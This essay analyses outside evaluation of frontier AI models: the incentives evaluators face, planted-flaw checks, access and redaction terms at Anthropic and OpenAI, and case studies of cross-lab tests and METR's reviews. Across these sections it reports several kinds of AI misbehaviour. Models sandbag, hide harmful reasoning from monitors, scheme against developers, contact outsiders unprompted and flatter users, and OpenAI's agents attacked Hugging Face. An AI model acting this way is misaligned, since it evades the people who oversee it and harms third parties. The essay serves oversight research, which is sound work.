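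The last check comes after release, when users run into a flaw that the evaluator did not report. With full logs, an investigator can work out which of the four steps failed. The evaluator may never have tested that area, may have made only a handful of attempts there, or may have recorded the failure without recognising or disclosing it. The developer has to keep the tested version of the model so that the investigator can try the flaw on it. A single miss should not count for much, since even a good evaluator may miss one flaw in five. The check also leaves out rare flaws that nobody has triggered yet.

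### Telling laziness from lack of skill

None of these checks measures effort alone, because an evaluator can miss a planted flaw through laziness, lack of skill or a mistaken belief about where to look.

A client can partly separate these causes by planting flaws of different difficulty. Some AuditBench behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers, and the agent reliably identified them through conversation. A competent evaluator who misses a flaw like that probably hasn't looked. Missing only the hard flaws suggests that the evaluator lacked the skill or tools to find them. However, an easy flaw takes perhaps an hour to find, so finding it doesn't show how the evaluator spent the other thirty-nine hours.

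The timing of an evaluator's finds gives some evidence about those later hours. In the safety case described earlier, Clymer and colleagues have the developer plot the number of harmful requests each red-teamer gets fulfilled against the time spent. Red-teamers can choose the order of the requests, so they will probably start with the easiest, and the curve will flatten even if they keep working just as hard. Boredom would flatten it too. To tell the two apart, the developer could introduce a moderately easy flaw late in the engagement and see how quickly the red-teamer finds it.

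A client can verify that an evaluator did some work without judging the evaluator's skill. To verify that the evaluator worked well, the client needs someone who knows the field to read the transcripts and notice any obvious follow-up questions the evaluator didn't ask.

### Searching only for what will be checked

An evaluator who knows about the checks may work only to pass them. If the contract says there are ten planted flaws, an evaluator paid to find them can stop at the tenth. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite research showing that narrow training alters a small, readable part of a model's internals, so an evaluator with access to those internals could look for any traces left by the training that planted the flaws, instead of searching for flaws.

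The client's choice of which flaws to plant also affects where the evaluator searches. Suppose the evaluator with ten hours and two areas to search now believes a real flaw is equally likely to be in either. If the client pays only for planted flaws and is known to put four out of five in area 1, the evaluator will spend 8.5 hours there and 1.5 in area 2, the same split as the earlier evaluator who believed the flaw was probably in area 1. The chance of finding the real flaw drops from 63 to 54 per cent on average, and to 26 per cent if it is in area 2.

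If a developer hires a critic for a different view of the dangers, but pays that critic to find flaws its own engineers planted, the critic will search the places those engineers already had in mind. The engineers' prior then replaces the critic's. The developer can avoid this by paying equally for real flaws, keeping the number and location of the planted ones secret, and asking someone with a different view to choose them. It could also put back real flaws that users found in earlier versions, which its own staff did not think of.

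## Who controls access and publication in outside evaluations of AI

A regulator who wants logs, planted flaws or a repeat test needs someone to give the evaluator access to the model. If the model is unreleased, the developer controls that access and usually also has a say in what the evaluator may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators and then had to negotiate terms, which show how much control each company kept.

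Independence, as defined at the start, means freedom from five kinds of tie to a developer:

- money, if the developer pays the evaluator or gives it other business
- ownership, if the developer or a rival owns part of the evaluator, or the evaluator's staff own shares in the developer
- staff, if evaluators used to work for the developer or hope to
- access, if the evaluator needs models, records or conversations that the developer can refuse
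- editorial control, if the developer can cut, delay or block the evaluator's report

In August 2026, METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It still cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

### What the evaluators asked for

Evaluators published their own terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. The forum is a group of twelve organisations. More than 200 researchers had signed by October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and, in a personal capacity, staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce. They set five conditions:

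1. Developers should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Developers should embed several organisations with differing viewpoints and expertise, and encourage them to report where they disagree with one another and with the company's employees.
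3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and able to speak to the company's board without a filter. They should be able to publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process that protects only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. Developers should not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would continue if they reached them.
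5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but not to sensitive data that belongs to customers or other third parties.

Read literally, the first condition would stop evaluators from earning the bounties and accuracy bonuses discussed earlier. Only the second condition concerns evaluators' beliefs, and the signatories do not explain how a developer could tell whether two organisations really hold different views.

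The signatories cite AEF-1, the forum's voluntary standard, as an example of suitable terms. Besides the disclosures mentioned earlier, AEF-1 requires that the developer not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator have enough technical access to do the assessment. AEF-1 allows some ties as long as they are disclosed. For example, an evaluation can go ahead even if a rival company owns part of the evaluator, provided the ownership is disclosed.

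### Money and ownership

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. It said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government funds, but that neither exists yet.

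Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the arrangement doesn't meet the letter's first condition. Being such a large customer could make Accenture a better or worse evaluator. Anthropic can't easily intimidate it, and it needs to know about faults in a tool it relies on. But it also has a reason to protect the reputation of a product it has adopted so widely. Direct payment adds the pressure that made auditors in Gujarat lenient.

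Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, had already proposed a pooled fund. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay evaluators, who would have to stop evaluating a company after a set period. Like the Gujarat reform, this would prevent clients from choosing or directly paying their evaluators.

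Goodfire has the most complicated ownership. The company studies the internal workings of models and agreed in November to assess OpenAI's models. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If Anthropic still holds its stake, one of Goodfire's owners could benefit from alarming findings about OpenAI. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

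Goodfire will also work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who want to find and fix problems during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. If so, OpenAI has little to gain from a lenient report, but Goodfire's findings would be weaker evidence for outsiders deciding whether to trust OpenAI.

### Who decides what the public reads

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to a Reuters report, carried by The Indian Express, that quoted people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the embedded evaluation teams at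 work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

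Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. They have three tiers, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (NDTV).

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute in public | None announced |
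| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is also at an early stage. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will do the work.

Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (internal design). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot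 see the embedded team's work.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can redact material in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly that a redaction is excessive, without revealing what it covers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

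Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic chose METR itself and can choose another evaluator next time.

If the developer redacts a transcript but leaves the conclusion, the reader can't check the conclusion against the transcript and has to trust the evaluator, as with a report that found no problems. The evaluator's independence therefore matters more as the developer redacts more.

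### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The terms for Apollo Research, a safety organisation, show how limits on access and publication work together. Six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
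- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can query unreleased models and earlier versions saved during training, and OpenAI will provide relevant code, training data and records from its monitoring systems. This access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, insecure or a risk to intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

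OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for removals because a finding looks bad. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

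Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI has not approved this engineer as a contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation. After hearing the engineer's account, Apollo can look for records of the outage, but these may fall outside the agreed period. If OpenAI also declines to confirm the account, Apollo can report only that it asked for confirmation and did not get it, so the public would know that something was missing but not whether it was serious.

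In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the terms. She said that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She believes employees help evaluators find their own blind spots. The people OpenAI chooses may share the company's assumptions about where flaws are likely, so the approved list affects where Apollo searches as well as what it can publish.

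OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In response to the criticism, OpenAI said that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for confirming things they learn informally. Apollo itself called the pilot an ambitious first step. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, but concluded that the terms don't fulfil Altman's promise.

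METR has more freedom over where to look under its agreement with OpenAI. It will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR will set its own priorities and design its own searches within the agreed access. The fourth assessor, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

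### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees being willing to talk. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR while METR investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking information about the design of its models to an outside safety researcher, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in their chats with that person. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach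 of trust’*, OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns.

The researchers dispute this. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says his job included communicating with METR, and that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had done so, without giving details or a written explanation. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The three had also been warning colleagues that new model designs could make AI systems harder to monitor.

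Outsiders don't have enough evidence to tell which account is true. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cooperate less with METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month. Their other fear, that colleagues would become afraid to speak, is harder to check. Even if OpenAI had good reason for the dismissals, employees who are unsure what they are allowed to share may say less to an evaluator.

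The dispute also involved the same kind of information that Anthropic keeps from METR. An evaluator would want to know about a new design that makes a model harder to monitor, but such a design is also among a developer's most valuable secrets.

### Why developers limit access

Security is a strong reason to limit evaluators' access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who can retrain a model or study its safety filters may learn how to defeat them, and attackers could use that knowledge if it leaked. Detailed data on the probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal its size and design. Someone who evaluates several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

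Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds several developers' secrets would be an attractive target.

Secrecy may also make AI development safer. In November, METR published a report, with many redactions, on how far AI is accelerating Anthropic's own research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. Anyone who thinks rapid progress is dangerous has to take this argument seriously,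 though the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that a developer's internal teams know in depth how they built a model, and that few outside organisations can test one rigorously and securely. Repeating a developer's tests exactly may require infrastructure that the developer cannot safely share. Longer evaluations take up employees' time and can delay a release. A developer could reasonably reserve the deepest access for the models most likely to be dangerous. If evaluators insist on every condition in the letter, the developer may also refuse access to all of them.

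These are better reasons for withholding evidence from the public than from an evaluator under a duty of secrecy. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the risk of leaks with methods other industries use, such as temporary accounts, records of every file opened and supervised reading rooms. The arguments also don't show that the developer should have the final say on what is confidential. One of Reuters' sources noted that a trade secret can be what makes a model risky. An outside arbiter sworn to secrecy could rule on disputed redactions without exposing the secret to rivals.

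### Deeper access and the next invitation

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of its internal workings, and white-box access allows the evaluator to inspect it fully and retrain it. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access, more information and more time all reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. In the sandbagging game described earlier, the investigators initially missed one model and exposed it only after they were allowed to retrain it. But in 2025, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

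Deeper access also gives an evaluator more to lose if the developer does not invite it back, which may lead it to disclose less. In the example at the start, the first three steps together succeeded 36 per cent of the time, and the evaluator disclosed 70 per cent of what it found. If deeper access raised the success rate to 60 per cent, the decision maker would benefit as long as the evaluator disclosed more than 42 per cent of what it found.

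METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, have described how this concern affected one report. OpenAI invited them to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and a planned two-day visit became six days over three visits. The evaluators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the evaluators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that when deciding what to write and redact, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

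An evaluator who cares only about exposing flaws could have the same concern. Suppose each visit has a 60 per cent chance of revealing a serious flaw. The developer invites the evaluator back 90 per cent of the time after a mild report and 60 per cent after a harsh one, and the relationship ends the first time it doesn't. An evaluator who plans to report every later flaw can expect 2.1 more visits if it reports the current flaw and 3.2 if it hides that flaw. The extra 1.1 visits would lead to about 0.64 more reports of serious flaws, which is less than the one report it would give up by hiding the current flaw.

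The result is the same with other numbers, because hiding a flaw gains the evaluator at most a chance to report a similar one later. But this evaluator would be willing to drop a minor finding or a blunt sentence if that improved its chance of returning. METR and Redwood's account fits this pattern, since they adjusted the report's tone but kept their conclusions. An evaluator that also needs access to attract staff, donors or paying clients has more to lose, and might hide the serious flaw too.

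METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic and kept its access. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which relied partly on non-public material, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. The review first appeared in May, and in October Anthropic gave METR its highest tier of access. Other developers might react differently. METR is also unusually well known, so dropping it would attract attention, and a smaller evaluator might not have the same protection.

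### What the law requires so far

The EU comes closest to giving outside evaluators a legal right of access, which would mean they didn't need a developer's invitation. According to Koivula and Tlaie, its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies when signatories need an independent assessment. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the code does not explain what each means in practice. They suggest matching these to black-box, grey-box and white-box access.

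The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. The AI Act mentions access through a programming interface and further technical means such as source code. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, described a draft rule that would add access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the systems it runs on, as well as every level of access the developer's employees have. Evaluators working for the Commission under such a rule would have less reason to please the developer than METR or Apollo has.

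In the United States, developers still have more choice. California's scheme for designating independent verifiers is optional, and Illinois will not require annual audits until 2028. The White House accord that leading AI executives signed in September includes independent evaluation as one of four measures but does not specify how the reviews should work. OpenAI presents its November agreements partly as a way to keep that commitment.

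The Gujarat example shows that requiring audits by law may not be enough. The Illinois audits will be much more useful if developers cannot seek out a lenient auditor.

### Shared staff, donors and beliefs

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman argues that most of the forum's members are too close to the AI industry to count as independent. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluation organisations, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The co-founder of Guidelight, one signatory's organisation, had previously advised OpenAI and worked for a charity that funds AI safety. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned partly with catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust an organisation with similar links to BP and Shell to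 evaluate oil companies.

People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) describes several gaps in it. AEF-1's checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently left such a job or are discussing one. The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One member of METR's November assessment team was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment.

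The standard also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator financially, but it does not expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. American heart associations, by contrast, let a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Bak-Coleman further objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with the promise of future access and that an evaluator's donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

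A defender of AEF-1 could answer that it requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts in general, so they would have to disclose a job offer even though the checklist omits it. Bak-Coleman took the METR case from METR's own disclosures. METR also has a broader test, based on whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Disclosure addresses the complaint about secrecy better than the complaint about influence, because an evaluator who discloses a job offer may still be influenced by it. Asking every question on Bak-Coleman's list would place very little burden on evaluators.

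Stricter rules about past employment would have larger drawbacks. Most people who have trained advanced models learned to do so at a few companies, so excluding them would remove some of the most skilled evaluators. Former employees may also disagree with the company they left and know which problems it tends to overlook.

Bak-Coleman is mainly concerned with influence and public trust, but a shared background can affect findings even if nobody influences the evaluator. An evaluator may take no money from a developer and still share colleagues, donors and training with the developer's safety team. If both expect the same flaws, they will tend to search the same places, much as programmers at two universities made the same mistakes without speaking to each other.

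All four of OpenAI's first assessors are working on alignment and safeguards. OpenAI gave them different questions, which should reduce duplication, but the questions reflect OpenAI's view of what matters most. The assessors don't necessarily share that view. Transluce, for example, has also evaluated how models behave on mental health, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic shows that people who worry about the same risk can judge the evidence differently. Donor and career links are only indirect evidence of beliefs.

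A more direct method would be for each evaluator and the developer's safety team to write down privately, before the search, how likely they think each type of flaw is. Suppose an unpaid evaluator and the developer both put the probability of a flaw in three areas at 60, 30 and 10 per cent, while a paid contractor puts it at 30, 30 and 40. The unpaid evaluator would look better on a conflict-of-interest form, but the contractor is more likely to search the third area. The developer could use both and let someone else control the contractor's fee and report.

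## What outside evaluators of AI have found that developers had not

Evaluators and developers seldom write down what they expect to find, but in several cases both have published findings about the same model or incident. Comparing those findings gives some idea of what the outside evaluator added. It is harder to tell whether the addition came from a different belief, incentive, skill, question or level of access.

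An outside team may find new flaws simply because it is the second team to look. Suppose a model has 100 flaws and the developer's team has an even chance of finding each one. It finds about 50. A second team with the same chance, whose misses are unrelated to the first team's, finds about 25 of the other 50, even if it also works for the developer. The developer therefore needs to know what a second in-house team would have found before crediting the outsiders' independence, and almost none of the cases that follow include that comparison.

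### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in text before they answer. OpenAI (2025) reported on its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company's staff tested the other's models through the public API, and each company relaxed some external filters for the other. Customers were already using all six models, so no release depended on the results.

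Anthropic relied heavily on a Claude-based AI agent that played users in invented situations. Its scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI mostly reused tests it had designed for its own models. Both companies ran the same tests on their own models, which gave readers a comparison.

| Area | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with clearly harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than Claude. Sonnet 4 and o3 were similarly cautious. |
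| Flattery and excessive agreement | Anthropic | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree, including both Claude models. |
| Reporting apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked | Anthropic | Every model did this occasionally, Opus 4 slightly more than the rest. |
| Keeping to the operator's instructions when a user objects | OpenAI | Claude did slightly better than o3. |
| Resisting prompts that try to defeat a model's safety training | OpenAI | Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini. |
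| Inventing facts | OpenAI | Claude refused up to 70 per cent of questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused fewer and invented more. |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on. |

OpenAI treated most of Anthropic's findings as confirmation. It had already found its reasoning models to be more robust than its others, and it wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities. This may well be true, but a company has an obvious reason to claim it already knew about a fault. Outsiders could check the claim only if OpenAI had published a dated list of known faults before it saw Anthropic's results.

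Anthropic's findings on unusual topics are the most likely to have been new to OpenAI. OpenAI singled out Anthropic's tests for whistleblowing, "bizarre behaviour" and spiritual language as covering less conventional situations than those OpenAI itself prioritised. Anthropic had a particular reason to test these topics, because it had already seen Claude 4 models contact outsiders about wrongdoing and drift into quasi-spiritual language in very long conversations. It then found milder or rarer versions of both in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's experience with its own models had given it different beliefs about what a language model might do, so it tested for different things. This explains the findings better than a difference in skill, since OpenAI could surely have built similar tests.

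The effect of rivalry is harder to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI could each gain customers by embarrassing the other, yet Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as Anthropic's own models or better, and OpenAI reported that Claude had the best results on conflicting instructions. These favorable findings may be honest, or they may reflect courtesy, since the companies were testing each other at the same time and either could answer a harsh report with another. They exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, and without the drafts outsiders cannot tell whether either company softened its conclusions.

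Some differences in the results come from how well each team knew the models. For its test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI took prompts that human red-teamers had used to mislead particular OpenAI models and replayed them to Claude. Prompts tailored to one model usually work less well on another, and OpenAI acknowledged that Claude's strong result was to be expected for this reason. If Anthropic's staff had spent the same hours attacking Claude, they might have found weaknesses that OpenAI's replay missed.

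Limited access also restricted what Anthropic could test. It dropped tests that required seeing a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not work with the interface needed to test it. Neither company tried to rank the models precisely.

The exercise also produced an outside finding that OpenAI itself corrected. In one of OpenAI's tests of resistance to attack, Claude appeared to do worse than o3, but the two were about equal once OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. An evaluator less willing to reread the transcripts would have reported a nonexistent fault in a competitor's product.

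### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models are safe, which is different from searching the models for flaws. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action by the model itself that contributes to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and some test data, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed key employees. METR takes no payment for this kind of work, according to its *Featured Research*.

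METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. METR thought the claim did not cover simple reasoning, and that a model might act on bad goals "instinctively", without writing anything suspicious in the text that Anthropic monitored. This slightly lowered METR's confidence in the conclusion. METR was objecting to an inference, and Anthropic's staff could have raised the same objection from the same evidence.

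An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine and three. Anthropic revised its report to address many of the issues, but it answered others by giving METR more information, which suggests that some were gaps in what METR knew. METR also added new issues between drafts. The net drop of 11 issues therefore doesn't show how many mistakes METR caught.

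In this case, an Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's safety arguments also wrote a review, and METR received a draft of it. Comparing the two reviews would reveal more than most comparisons about what an outsider adds, but METR could read the internal review before finishing its own. METR might therefore have borrowed points from it, which would create overlap, or left out points it already covered, which would create differences.

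The second review had a clearer result. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

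The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. METR pointed out that the answers were so compatible with any risk from zero to 50 per cent that they could not support a claim that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording and prepared a second version of its review on that assumption.

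Rechecking only the alarming answers can bias a survey even if nobody presses employees to change them. Suppose 25 of 100 employees believe a model meets the threshold, and one in five employees, whatever their view, misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey will show 35 positive answers, 15 of them mistaken. If the company rechecks only those 35, it will remove the 15 mistakes and report 20 instead of 25, because it never finds the five people who meant to say yes but ticked no. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed its employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

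METR found the miscount only because Anthropic gave it the information, but access alone doesn't explain the finding, since Anthropic's staff had the same information and had explained the missing answer away. METR may have taken the missing answer more seriously because Anthropic's staff had an interest in a clean result, or because METR's earlier controlled trials of AI's effect on programmers had left it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

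Anthropic treated progress in AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields. In its review, METR thought this was probably right but did not investigate it in depth because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion, relying on its own tests of the model and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field.

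### How fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it received, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, but for the public version Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

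METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The next table lists the results beside other estimates, which do not all measure the same thing. A system card is the technical report a developer publishes about a model.

| Source of estimate | What it covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | Expected speed-up this year | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
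| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card | Progress in model capabilities | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | Progress in model capabilities | 1.7 times |
| METR's benchmark trend | The same, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement | Progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic employees in informal polls | Their own productivity | About 12 times |

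METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's most recent system card because METR included data from newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models, which finished training between July and October. The difference comes from access and timing, and it is small, since 1.7 lies well inside METR's range of uncertainty.

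Anthropic's staff supplied the data and worked closely with METR on the analysis, so they could also see the trend that METR found. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also promised a separate report with Anthropic's analysis.

METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public therefore knew less than Anthropic did. METR improved disclosure more than search, two of the four steps from a flaw to a report. Its conclusion counts as a new finding if the decision maker is the public, but not if it is Anthropic.

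METR corrected the insiders in the other direction on the polls. It treated the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

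This investigation is unusual in having some record of what people expected. Kwa, a METR researcher, published an estimate in July, a month before the work began (Kwa, 2026). Anthropic had announced that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that coding tools alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, and noted that others at METR disagreed. The estimate is not a forecast of METR's result, because output per researcher differs from the pace of model improvement.

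Most of the evidence suggests that METR did not expect AI progress to accelerate much. In a German version of its report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress has depended on more computing power. Mowshowitz also writes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

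A finding that contradicts the evaluator's expectation is harder to dismiss as wishful thinking. Suppose any evaluator would report a real acceleration 90 per cent of the time. If there were no acceleration, an evaluator who expected one might still report it 40 per cent of the time, and one who doubted it 10 per cent. A real acceleration then makes a report of it 2.25 times as likely from the believer and nine times as likely from the doubter. If METR's staff did begin as doubters, their report deserves more weight than the same report from people who had been predicting acceleration for years.

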